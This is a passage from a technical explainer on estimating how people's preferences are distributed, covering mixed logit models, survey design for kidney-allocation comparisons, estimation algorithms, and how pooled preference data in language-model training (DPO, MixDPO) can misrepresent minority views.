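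The number of answers needed from each person can still be inconveniently large. In the 70/30 population, the series estimate averages +0.05 with one answer per person and +0.08 with two or three. It becomes negative, and so ranks the options correctly, only at eight answers. Very consistent respondents make many repetitions necessary. Here the 30% group has a q of 0.953, and powers of a number that close to 1 shrink slowly.

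Aiyer and Shao's fourth method reduces the average number of answers by a technique called Russian roulette. The probability that a user's first k answers all favour the first option is pᵏ. The method can therefore estimate the k-th term of the series by recording +1/k if the first k answers all favour the first option, −1/k if they all favour the second, and 0 otherwise. Estimating every term would take infinitely many answers, so the method draws a random stopping point for each user and uses only the answers up to it. It divides each term by the probability of reaching that term, which on average makes up for the terms it skips. A cap on the stopping point still has to grow as log(1/Δ), but the expected number of answers stays constant as Δ shrinks. In simulations with Δ between 0.06 and 0.002, it never exceeded 2.24. The analyst needs some idea of Δ in advance to set the cap. A version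 without a cap avoids this, but it occasionally asks a user a great many questions.

These methods reduce the number of answers each person must give, but they still require many people. Even if analysts knew each respondent's gap exactly, they would need about 340 respondents from the 70/30 population for the average of −0.2 to be two standard errors below zero.

Aiyer and Shao also ran simulations based on data from LM Arena, a platform where users compare the answers of two language models. They grouped Arena prompts into 30 clusters, fitted Bradley-Terry scores in each cluster, and used the scores of five models as utilities, with Δ set to 0.005. They then shifted the mix of prompts from the actual one towards one designed to defeat the obvious method, while keeping the average utilities fixed. The obvious method needed far more repetitions on the harder mixes, while the number needed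 by the other three methods hardly changed. The repeated answers had to be simulated because Arena users vote too few times to supply them. Its January 2024 dataset contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### What linear utility adds

If utility is a weighted sum of features, there is a way to learn the average preference from one answer per person. Near a gap of zero, the logit curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1/4. When two options differ in their features by a small amount δ, person i picks the first with a probability of about 1/2 + βᵢ·δ/4. Averaging over people gives

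pooled win probability ≈ 1/2 + (average of βᵢ)·δ/4.

Suppose the 70/30 population has a single feature, with a coefficient of 1 for the 70% and −3 for the 30%. For a feature difference of 0.1, the utility gaps are 0.1 and −0.3, and the first option's pooled win probability is 0.495, as the approximation predicts. The second option, which has the higher average utility, wins slightly more often. For a difference of 1, the approximation predicts 0.45 but the true value is 0.526, so the first option wins more often despite its lower average utility. The option with the higher average utility wins the pooled majority as long as the feature difference is below about 0.7.

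Comparing similar options requires many answers. A pooled win probability of 0.495 differs from 0.5 by two standard errors only after about 40,000 answers. With a feature difference of 0.3, the pooled win probability is 0.489 and about 8,000 answers are enough. Larger feature differences give a stronger signal until the flattening of the curve begins to cancel the gain, and the analyst does not know beforehand where that happens.

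When utility is linear in K features, close comparisons in K independent directions determine the whole population-average preference vector, and therefore the average utility gap between any two options, however different. Without linearity, close comparisons reveal average preferences only between similar options.

How choice probabilities change near a point can also reveal more than the average preference. In *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) proved that choices determine the entire mixing distribution of a multinomial logit, without any assumption about its shape. Their proof needs features to vary only locally, whereas related papers relied on a feature that varies over a very large range. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) showed how to recover the moments of the coefficients, such as their means and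 variances, in a more general class of utility models.

This does not carry over to single pairwise answers when utility is purely a weighted sum, because the answers of people with opposite coefficients cancel out in every pair. To learn the spread of preferences, the analyst needs larger choice sets or several answers per person.

Real surveys can also lack the local variation that the theorem requires. The kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, for example, used only two values for each feature. *Nonparametric classes for identification in random coefficients models* (2021) describes how less variation in the features requires stronger assumptions about the mixing distribution. According to *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016), the conditions of Fox and colleagues allow only irregular identification of the distribution function and its percentiles, so estimates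 of them improve more slowly with sample size than estimates of ordinary averages do. The share of people who favour one option over another is such a quantity, so a latent majority is harder to estimate than an average preference unless the analyst assumes a shape for the distribution.

### Answers that change

The methods that use repeated answers assume that a person's preferences stay fixed and that the person makes a fresh decision each time. To keep people from repeating their earlier answers from memory, both kidney studies of repeated answers changed which patient appeared on the left and the order of the features.

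Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for a study with simple patient descriptions and 82 for a second study with more detailed ones. People changed their answers to controversial questions about 10–18% of the time. In the second study, on pairs where almost everyone agreed, respondents gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time. A window also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so accidental choices explain little of the instability.

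Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. They fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, then grouped people by how stable their answers were and how closely their models agreed. The 147 people who were relatively stable on both measures came to rely on fewer features over time. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and changed how they weighted them between sessions. Models fitted to individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group than in the stable one.

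The effect of instability on the estimates depends on its cause. Suppose a person answers 10% of questions by tossing a coin. A true utility gap of 2 is then estimated as 1.68, and a gap of 4 as 2.65. The estimated coefficients shrink, most of all for people who would otherwise be the most consistent. The person's ranking of the options stays the same, but they have less influence on a ranking by average utility.

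If a person's weights change between sessions, a model with one coefficient vector per person estimates a blend of the old and new weights and treats the remaining difference as noise. Asking all the repeated questions in one session avoids this, but a passing mood then looks like a lasting preference, and the model overstates how much people differ. Repeating questions both within and between sessions, as Keswani and colleagues did, lets the analyst compare the variation within a session with the variation between sessions, but it does not show which answer to respect. In the extended version of their paper, they note that people might use fewer features because they are tired or because they have worked out what they think, and that choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

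### Indecision and competing priorities

Some people would rather not choose at all. Saravanan and colleagues show that forced answers completely hide how many such people there are. An even split could come from people with no preference either way, and repeating the question does not reveal them. Only an option to abstain does. Many datasets lack this option. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) found no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties, and noted that instructions to raters typically exclude them.

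In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested how forcing people to choose affects their answers. They gave 15 questions about kidney patients to 60 people who had to choose and to 62 people who could also answer "flip a coin". The second group answered "flip a coin" 30% of the time. The table shows how often each group favoured the more popular patient, along with two common ways of handling the coin flips.

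| Treatment of answers | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin flips discarded | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin flips counted as half a vote each | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

Neither treatment reproduces the forced answers, and both differences are statistically significant. When forced to choose, people who would have flipped a coin evidently do not choose at random, nor in the same proportions as people with a clear preference.

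The simplest model of indecision adds a third response to the logit. If d is the utility gap, the two patients receive scores of d and −d, indecision receives a score of λ, and the probability of each response is proportional to e raised to its score. Indecision is then most likely when the gap is small. In a second survey with 40 comparisons per person, McElfresh and colleagues fitted this and several other models to 106 people who had used the coin at least once. The best model varied between people, so "flip a coin" does not have one meaning that applies to everyone. The small-gap model fitted best for 27% of them, and a model in which people avoid choosing when both patients have strong claims fitted best for another 21%. An ordinary logit was best for 5%, and a neural network, which does not explain the indecision, was best for 28%.

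McElfresh and colleagues also observed that when two patients differed only in having three or four drinks a week, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, while most people who were allowed to flip a coin preferred to do so. This is a serious problem for estimating averages from similar options, because the linear model predicts a nearly even split for such a small difference, so a lopsided split makes the coefficient on drinking look enormous. Comparisons in which each patient is slightly better in some respect would remove the most obvious tie-breaker, though people may find others.

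In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) attribute some indecision to individuals having several priorities. In their model, a person is indifferent if none of these priorities bears much on a comparison, and conflicted if strong priorities point in opposite directions. They examined 20 interviews from an earlier kidney study, in which each participant talked through three comparisons. Eighteen participants showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, and eight did so on at least two comparisons. This evidence is indirect, since people can also speak hesitantly about a firm decision.

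Flanigan and Si then simulated people with five priorities who had to choose even when undecided. When undecided people followed their most important priority, the estimates overstated how much they cared about it. When they favoured the candidate most like themselves, they appeared to value their own characteristics. The estimated weights were off by 14–24% of the largest possible error. Choices based on these weights lost at most 2.6% of the available utility on average, but between 17% and 39% in the worst cases.

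In the same simulations, letting people report indecision made learning faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. It was 0.16 when people always gave a decisive answer and followed the logit exactly, and 0.34 when the analyst discarded the undecided answers. "I can't decide" is informative because people give that answer when the competing considerations nearly balance. The gain would be smaller if people used the response to avoid effort, or if the survey, unlike the simulation, did not choose each question based on earlier answers.

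Some priorities cannot appear in pairwise comparisons. Suppose someone cares mostly about spreading kidneys equally between two groups and slightly about favouring their own family. When asked about one pair of patients, they cannot apply the first priority without knowing who else will receive a kidney, so their answers reflect only the second. Flanigan and Si prove that a model can fit such answers perfectly and still lead to a rule that always favours the family. More questions of the same kind would not help, so researchers would have to ask about whole allocation rules or ask people directly what their priorities are.

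### Whom to ask, and how much each person counts

A mixing distribution describes the preferences of the people who answered, so the analyst must decide which population the ranking is for and how the respondents relate to that population. The kidney studies mostly asked members of the public, whose views may differ from those of patients or doctors.

If some groups answer more readily than others, weighting can correct for it. Suppose the people with a gap of −3 in the 70/30 population are all over 65, and that this age group makes up 30% of the population but only 10% of the sample. The unweighted average gap is then +0.6, although the true value is −0.2. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is 3 for the older respondents and 0.78 for the others. These weights bring the average back to −0.2. Weighting reduces precision,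 and 1,000 respondents with these weights give an estimate about as precise as 690 from a representative sample would. The weights should apply to people and not to individual answers, because otherwise someone who answers forty questions counts ten times as much as someone who answers four.

Ali and colleagues aimed for a sample balanced by gender, age, ethnicity, political orientation and country. This helps in comparing groups but does not make the sample representative. If a group is 10% of the population and half of the sample, its members need small weights before the results can describe the population.

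Weighting assumes that the people who answered resemble the others in their group. Repeating questions makes this assumption less likely to hold, because people drop out. Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people, but only 132 passed the attention checks and completed all five sessions. If those who stay are more patient or have firmer opinions, weighting by age or gender will not correct for it. A practical compromise is to ask a large and carefully drawn sample a few questions each and to repeat questions with a random subset, as Saravanan and colleagues suggest. The analyst can then check whether those who completed the repeats gave the same first answers as everyone else.

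## Estimating how preferences are distributed

Fitting a mixed logit means finding the mixing distribution that makes the survey's answers most probable. As before, the model multiplies the logit probabilities of a person's answers and then averages over the population. For person i, who has answered T questions, the product is

Kᵢ(β) = L(answer 1; β) × L(answer 2; β) × … × L(answer T; β).

The probability of the person's answers is the average of this product:

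Pᵢ(θ) = ∫ Kᵢ(β) f(β | θ) dβ.

The log-likelihood is the sum of ln Pᵢ(θ) over all respondents, and the analyst looks for the θ that makes it largest. If the survey has weights, the analyst multiplies each respondent's ln Pᵢ(θ) by that respondent's weight before summing.

The product goes inside the average because all of one person's answers come from the same coefficient vector. Suppose the options differ in a single feature, whose coefficient is normal across people with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. A respondent sees three comparisons in which the first option has one more unit of the feature, and picks the first option every time. Under the model, the probability of this is 0.289. Averaging the probability of each answer separately and then multiplying would give 0.602³ = 0.218. An analyst who made this mistake could not estimate the standard deviation from such comparisons, because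 a population in which everyone has a coefficient of 0.41 also picks the first option 60.2% of the time.

### Maximum simulated likelihood

With normal coefficients the integral has no exact formula, so the analyst replaces it with an average over a finite number of draws. Woerman, in *Week 11*, a set of econometrics slides, gives the steps:

1. Draw R standard normal numbers for every varying coefficient of every respondent, and keep them.
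2. Choose trial values for the means and standard deviations, and turn each number ω into a coefficient equal to the mean plus ω standard deviations.
3. For each respondent, compute the product of logit probabilities at each of the R coefficient vectors and average the R products.
4. Add up the logarithms of these averages, change the trial values to raise the total, and return to step 2 with the same numbers.

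Fresh draws in every round would make the simulated likelihood jump about, and the search might never settle.

The analyst can replace random draws with a Halton sequence, which spreads points evenly between 0 and 1 by filling gaps. The first point is 1/2, followed by 1/4 and 3/4, then the eighths. The analyst converts each point to the standard normal value with that cumulative probability. The sequence for a second coefficient uses thirds and ninths, the sequence for a third coefficient uses fifths, and so on through the prime numbers. The table shows the first seven points applied to the respondent who picked the first option three times.

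| Halton point | ω | Coefficient | Probability of one such answer | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.622 | 0.241 |
| 1/4 | −0.67 | −0.17 | 0.456 | 0.095 |
| 3/4 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.764 | 0.446 |
| 1/8 | −1.15 | −0.65 | 0.343 | 0.040 |
| 5/8 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.694 | 0.334 |
| 3/8 | −0.32 | 0.18 | 0.545 | 0.162 |
| 7/8 | 1.15 | 1.65 | 0.839 | 0.590 |
| Average | | | 0.609 | 0.273 |

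The simulated likelihood is 0.273 and its logarithm is −1.30. The exact values are 0.289 and −1.24. Seven points are too few to reach the tails, which here include people with large coefficients who almost always pick the first option.

With random draws, the simulated probability is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm by more than an equal overestimate raises it. For this respondent, the bias is about −0.3/R with R draws. Across a thousand such respondents, it would lower the log-likelihood by about 30 with 10 draws each and by about 3 with 100. The bias grows with the trial standard deviation, so too few draws tend to make the estimated disagreement too small.

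McFadden and Train note that the bias becomes negligible only if the number of draws grows faster than the square root of the number of respondents, and that moderate samples need considerably more draws than that square root. They also report that Halton sequences gave smaller errors than random draws in simulations. As an alternative, they describe the method of simulated moments, which uses the simulated probabilities without taking their logarithm. The number of draws then does not have to grow with the sample, but the estimates are usually somewhat less precise.

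Simulated likelihood works with any mixing distribution one can draw from, and standard software provides it. Estimation becomes slow and the likelihood hard to maximise when many coefficients vary and the analyst also estimates their correlations.

### Hierarchical Bayes

Hierarchical Bayes treats every respondent's coefficient vector as an unknown, alongside the population's mean and covariance matrix. The analyst first states a prior, which is a distribution describing what seemed plausible before the survey. With normal coefficients and a vague prior, the computer then cycles through three updates:

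1. Keeping everyone's coefficients fixed, it draws a new population mean from a normal distribution centred on their average. The covariance of this distribution is the population covariance divided by the number of respondents.
2. It draws a new population covariance matrix, which will usually be close to the observed covariance of the individual coefficients around that mean.
3. For each respondent, it proposes a small random change to the coefficient vector and computes K(β) × f(β) before and after. If the product rises, it accepts the change. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one.

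If the same respondent's current coefficient is 0.5 and the proposed value is 1.5, the probability of the three answers rises from 0.241 to 0.546, while the population density falls from 0.399 to 0.242. Their product is 1.37 times as large, so the coefficient moves to 1.5. A proposal to move back to 0.5 would be accepted 73% of the time. After thousands of cycles, the analyst discards the early values, and the rest form a sample from the posterior distribution, which describes what is plausible given the prior and the answers. This kind of random walk is called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

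Bayesian estimation does not require maximising the likelihood, handles correlated coefficients well and also produces estimates for individuals. But the Markov chain it uses can move so slowly that it appears to have converged before it has explored the plausible values, and the prior on the covariance matrix can influence the results when there are few respondents.

Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, found that simulated likelihood and hierarchical Bayes gave virtually equivalent estimates for individuals, and concluded that the choice between them is a matter of convenience and philosophy. A replication study, *Differences Between Classical and Bayesian Estimates for Mixed Logit Models* (2017), noted that belief in this similarity rested mainly on that one dataset. Speed does not clearly favour either method.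 In Krueger and Bansal's *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (2019), simulated likelihood run in parallel was 0.9 to 2.1 times as fast as Bayesian estimation by MCMC on a model whose coefficients vary between a person's answers as well as between people.

### Expectation-maximisation for latent classes

A latent class model with eight types and seven features has 56 coefficients and seven free shares, which is a lot to maximise at once. Expectation-maximisation breaks the task into ordinary logits. Train (2008), in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, gives the procedure:

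1. Choose starting shares and coefficients. The coefficients must differ between types, because identical types would receive identical updates for ever.
2. For each respondent, compute the probability of belonging to each type. This is the type's share times K at the type's coefficients, divided by the sum of the same product over all types.
3. Make each type's new share the average of these probabilities.
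4. For each type, fit an ordinary logit to everybody's answers, weighting each respondent by the probability of belonging to that type.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates stop changing.

In the earlier example, 60% of respondents cared only about life-years and picked patient A 88.1% of the time, and 40% cared only about waiting and picked A 11.9% of the time. A respondent who picks A twice belongs to the life-years type with probability 0.6 × 0.881² / (0.6 × 0.881² + 0.4 × 0.119²) = 0.988. For a respondent who picks A once and B once, the probability stays at 0.6, because both types are equally likely to give that pair of answers.

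No cycle of the expectation-maximization algorithm lowers the likelihood, and the algorithm requires only an ordinary logit routine that accepts weights. *Fitting nonparametric mixed logit models via expectation-maximization algorithm* (Pacifico, 2012) shows how to program it in Stata. Its main drawbacks are that it slows down near the end and tends to stop at a local maximum, where small changes to the estimates make the fit worse but a distant set of values would fit better.

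The analyst also has to choose the number of types. Train used a survey of 508 car buyers in Southern California, who ranked three vehicles in each of up to ten sets. The log-likelihood was −7,885 for a single logit, −6,254 for eight types and −5,953 for thirty. Adding types raises the log-likelihood even when they only fit noise, so analysts usually compare models by a criterion that penalises parameters. With k parameters and N respondents, the Akaike criterion (AIC) is −2 × log-likelihood + 2k, and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k × ln N. Lower values are better, and in Train's data AIC was lowest with 25 types and BIC with eight.

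Train also fitted a model with independent normal coefficients to the same answers and got a log-likelihood of −6,318 with only 14 parameters. Its BIC is 12,723, better than the eight-type model's 12,900, but the eight-type model has the better AIC. It is therefore unclear from these data whether the car buyers fall into types or vary smoothly.

### Faster approximations

Variational inference replaces the random walk of hierarchical Bayes with an optimisation. The analyst picks a simple family of distributions, usually normals, and adjusts their means and covariances to bring them as close as possible to the posterior. Braun and McAuliffe (2007), in *Variational inference for large-scale models of discrete choice*, applied this to the mixed logit and reported accuracy competitive with MCMC using a small fraction of the computation. In the simulations of *Bayesian Estimation of Mixed Multinomial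 Logit Models* (2019), one variant was up to 16 times faster than both MCMC and simulated likelihood. Most variants predicted choices and recovered the true parameters as well as the slower methods, but those that relied on one particular bound did worse.

A common shortcut is to treat individuals' coefficients as independent of the population parameters. Zhang, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2026), in *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice*, found that this slightly underestimated how much preferences vary. Their method approximates each individual's log-likelihood by a quadratic, which combines with a normal population distribution to give a normal distribution for that individual's coefficients. On a laptop, it fitted a million simulated choices by 10,000 decision-makers, with nine varying coefficients each, in 15 minutes, while two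 other variational methods took at least twice as long. The method also fitted 438,774 pasta purchases from 381 stores, with 56 correlated coefficients per store, in under two hours.

For a survey of a few hundred people, the slower methods are usually fast enough, and they avoid the variational approximation. Variational estimates are also hard to check on the datasets where they are most useful, because an exact comparison takes too long. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with MCMC only on samples of 10,000 choices.

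### Reading a table of estimates

If a coefficient is normally distributed across people, the share of people with a negative coefficient is the probability that a standard normal variable is below −mean/standard deviation. For a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, that share is 31%.

McFadden and Train present estimates from a Californian survey in which 4,654 people each chose one of six hypothetical vehicles. Four coefficients vary from person to person. The shares in the table follow from the published means and standard deviations.

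| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Share who like it | Share who dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric rather than petrol | −1.03 | 2.46 | 34% | 66% |
| Natural gas rather than petrol | 0.63 | 1.07 | 72% | 28% |
| Larger size | 1.44 | 7.46 | 58% | 42% |
| More luggage space | 1.70 | 5.99 | 61% | 39% |

The size of a coefficient depends on the feature's units. Vehicle size ranges only from 0 for a mini to 0.3 for a mid-size or large car, so its coefficient's standard deviation of 7.46 amounts to 2.2 units of utility between the smallest and largest vehicles. That is less than the 2.46 for electric power.

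The row for electric vehicles describes people with no college education who commute at least five miles a day. College education adds 0.77 to the mean, and a commute under five miles adds 0.37. College-educated people with the shorter commute have a mean of 0.11, and 52% of them favour electric vehicles, so the latent majority differs between the two groups.

Even large samples can leave these shares uncertain. The standard error of the mean for electric vehicles is 0.50. If we hold the standard deviation at its estimate and vary the mean over its 95% confidence interval, the share of people who like electric vehicles ranges from 21% to 49%. This range does not include uncertainty about the standard deviation.

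Each person in this survey chose only once, so the evidence for varying tastes comes from how the choices spread over the six vehicles. McFadden and Train think the large standard deviations partly reflect unrecorded similarities between vehicles. They also fitted a model in which two more coefficients vary. The standard deviation for electric vehicles rose from 2.46 to 3.38, but the mean also moved further from zero. None of the four shares changed by more than four percentage points. Shares can be more stable than the coefficients behind them because they depend only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation.

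### Estimating one person's coefficients

The fitted mixing distribution says how common each coefficient vector is, and a respondent's answers say how well each vector explains that person. Bayes' rule combines the two:

density of β given person i's answers = Kᵢ(β) f(β | θ) / Pᵢ(θ).

Train interprets this as the distribution of coefficients among all people who would give the same answers to the same questions. Its mean is the person's expected coefficient vector. Simulation estimates this mean by averaging the draws, weighting each by the probability of the person's answers under that draw. The choice-modelling software Biogeme does this by dividing one simulated average by another. For the respondent who picked the first option three times, the seven draws in the earlier table give an estimate of 0.98, compared with an exact value of 1.25.

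Taken alone, those three answers would fit best with an infinite coefficient. The estimate is much lower because the population contains few people with very large coefficients and many with moderate ones, who also often answer this way. When the person's log-likelihood is close to quadratic, the result is a weighted average of the value that best fits their own answers and the population mean. With one coefficient, the weight on the person's own answers is

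H / (H + 1/s²),

where s is the population standard deviation and H measures the information in the answers. An answer about a one-unit difference in the feature adds p(1 − p) to H, where p is the probability of picking the first option, so it adds at most 0.25. If s is 1, a person needs at least four such answers for a weight of one half and 36 for a weight of 90%.

This pull towards the mean makes each person's estimate more accurate on average, but the estimates vary less than the true coefficients. With three answers per person, the example can produce only four estimates:

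| Times the person picked the first option | Share of people | Expected coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.61 |
| 1 | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | 34% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 29% | 1.25 |

The individual estimates have a standard deviation of 0.61, although the true coefficients have a standard deviation of 1. Only 11% of people get a negative estimate, although 31% have a negative coefficient. To find how many people a ranking overrules, one should therefore use the fitted distribution, or average each person's probability of having a negative coefficient, rather than count the individual estimates.

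### Checking the estimates

A search for the maximum likelihood can stop at a local optimum, in which case different starting values give different likelihoods. The remedy is to run the search from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. For hierarchical Bayes, several chains with different starting points should end up covering the same range. A small improvement in the last cycle is weak evidence that expectation-maximisation has converged, so Train ran 50 cycles and checked that the last ten together had raised the log-likelihood by less than 0.05%. Hensher and Greene warn that searches with lognormal coefficients often get stuck, and suggest starting them from the estimates of a model with normal coefficients.

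To check whether there are enough draws, the analyst doubles the number and refits the model, repeating this until the estimates and standard errors stop changing. Ordinary standard errors can mislead in this check. In McFadden and Train's study, the usual formula gave the standard deviation for electric vehicles a standard error of 0.44 with 50 draws and 0.54 with 250, as if more draws had made the estimate less precise. A robust formula that allows for simulation noise gave 1.03 with 50 draws and 0.72 with 250.

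A model with too many types tends to produce tiny types, coefficients with implausible signs and very large standard errors. In Train's eight-type model, one type's price coefficient was −2.4 with a standard error of 7.0, while the average price coefficient across types was −3.7 with a standard error of 0.5. Part of the difference in standard errors arises because the numbering of the types is arbitrary. Train computed standard errors by refitting the model to resampled respondents, and two types can swap numbers from one resample to the next. AIC, BIC and tests of how well the model predicts the answers of respondents left out of the fit all help in choosing the number of types.

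The tails of the estimated preference distribution can depend on the shape the analyst assumes. Hensher and Greene estimated how much New Zealand drivers would pay to save travel time. Their normal, triangular and uniform models fitted about equally well, but the share of drivers who placed a negative value on saving time was 19% under the normal, 39% under the triangular and 38% under the uniform. Train's survey asked about alternative-fuel vehicles and the conventional car that each respondent had recently bought. With normal coefficients, 42% of respondents would prefer their own car if all the listed features were equal. In the eight-type model, only one type, with 25% of respondents, would do so. These respondents are a minority in both models, but the estimated size of that minority differs. Analysts can check for this sensitivity by refitting the model with another shape and comparing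 the shares that matter for the decision.

McFadden and Train also provide a quick test of whether a mixed logit is needed. The analyst fits a single logit, computes half the squared difference between each option's feature and the choice set's average (weighted by the fitted probabilities), and adds this as an extra feature. If the extra features improve the fit significantly, tastes probably vary. But the test often misses real differences. In two simulations with 1,000 choices each, it detected them 8% and 40% of the time at the 5% significance level, so a negative result does not justify settling for a single logit.

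### Strength of preference in language-model training

The mixed-logit training method in *MixDPO*, from January 2026, builds on direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a language model on pairs of responses without fitting a separate reward function. DPO defines a response's reward as the logarithm of the probability that the trained model gives it, minus the same logarithm for a fixed reference model. If Δr is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, the loss for each comparison is

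−ln [1 / (1 + e^(−βΔr))].

In this formula β is a single positive number, usually 0.1, which sets how strongly a reward difference affects the choice. MixDPO gives β a distribution and averages the logit probability over it before taking the logarithm. The lognormal version uses 16 random draws per update, as in simulated likelihood, and takes 2% longer to train than DPO. The gamma version has an exact formula, but the formula contains an infinite series, which the code cuts off after 1,000 terms. This version takes about 10% longer to train than DPO.

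The experiments used two models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, and three datasets. PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators and was designed to capture differences in values. Community Alignment covers several cultures, though the experiments used only its English part. Anthropic HH comes from about 115 crowd workers who judged helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that the trained model won.

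| Dataset and model | DPO | Lognormal MixDPO | Gamma MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The main result is that the gamma version gained 11.2 points over DPO on PRISM with Pythia, but it lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH. The lognormal version never did worse than DPO in this table, but only its gain on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant. Fuller results in the appendix show the gamma version gaining 5.3 points on PRISM with Pythia (64.0%, against 58.7% for DPO), so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

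*MixDPO* interprets the estimated variance of β as a measure of how much preferences vary. This variance fell quickly on Anthropic HH and stayed higher on the other two datasets. The evidence for this interpretation is indirect. The loss averages over β separately for each comparison, as if every answer came from a new person, even though PRISM records who gave each answer. Training also changes the reward difference Δr, and a larger Δr with a more variable β can produce the same choice probability as a smaller Δr with a fixed β.

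A more basic limitation, which *MixDPO* acknowledges, is that only the strength of preference varies between annotators. Because β is always positive, everyone in the model prefers whichever response has the higher reward. If 60% of annotators firmly prefer one response and 40% firmly prefer the other, MixDPO can only represent them as a population that weakly prefers the first. To represent the disagreement, the model would need coefficients whose sign can differ between annotators, or a separate reward function for each type of annotator.

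## Estimating the average preference without modelling each person

Ranking options by average utility requires only the direction of the population-average preference vector, because doubling every coefficient leaves the order unchanged. An analyst who could estimate that direction from pooled answers would not need the mixing distribution, and could use datasets with one anonymous answer per person. However, fitting a single logit to the pooled answers generally does not recover the average when people's preferences differ.

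### A single logit ranks by Borda score

Write P(d) for the logit probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)) and p(a, b) for the pooled win probability of a over b. Suppose there are unlimited answers, every pair of options comes up equally often, and each option a has its own free score s(a). The log-likelihood is highest when, for every option a,

Σ P(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ p(a, b),

where both sums run over the other options b. The right-hand side is a's Borda score times the number of rivals, and the left-hand side is larger for options with larger fitted scores. The fitted scores therefore put the options in order of their Borda scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for any influence on people's answers that the model's inputs leave out. Their version adds a small penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite when one option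 always wins.

A single logit fitted to the ten respondents' noisy comparisons of patients A, B and C therefore ranks them in that order, while average utility ranks them C, B, A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but badly harms the students who need the grant.

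Borda scores can also favour a compromise that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equally common types of reader. The first type gives long, medium and short summaries utilities of 4, 1 and 0, the second 0, 1 and 4, and the third 0, 1 and 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but they win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other lengths, so a single logit ranks them first.

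If some options come up more often than others, the Borda score becomes a weighted average, and the ranking can depend on how the analyst sampled the options. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the people have utilities of 6, 1 and 4 for responses A, B and C, and the other half have 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average utility. A single logit ranks B first if C makes up 2% of the sample, but ranks A first if C makes up 4%. More data does not remove this dependence. The same team estimated utilities for political groups from 1,519 Pew survey questions and found that changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

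### People with firm preferences count for less

When utility is a weighted sum of features, the single logit fits one vector c in place of the free scores. Let x be the difference in features between two options. At the best fit,

E[P(x·c) x] = E[P(x·β) x],

where E averages over pairs and, on the right, also over people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, worked out what this implies when x follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. For a fixed β, a standard identity called Stein's lemma says that the average of P(x·β) x over pairs equals Σβ times the average slope of the logit curve. That slope is P(1 − P). Using the identity on both sides and cancelling Σ gives

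c ∝ E[w(β) β], where w(β) is the average of P(x·β)(1 − P(x·β)) over pairs.

The single logit therefore returns a weighted average of people's vectors. The weight w(β) is the variance of a person's answer to a typical question. It is 0.25 for someone who is always indifferent and close to zero for someone who nearly always has a strong preference.

In the earlier 70/30 population, 70% of people have a coefficient of 1 and 30% have −3. If feature differences have a standard deviation of 1, the weights are 0.207 and 0.115, respectively. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.207 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.115 × 3 = +0.04, although the true average is −0.2.

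As a person's preferences get stronger, their contribution, w(β)β, levels off, because the weight w(β) shrinks only in inverse proportion to the length of β. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that people with extremely strong preferences are ignored in the limit. In the example, the size of the contribution is 0.21 for a coefficient of 1 and 0.34 for a coefficient of −3, and it can never exceed 0.40.

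Choices alone cannot distinguish strong feelings from careful answering, so it is unclear whether this discount is a fault. It may give too little weight to the people with the most at stake, or it may remove some of the extra influence that careful people have on the average vector.

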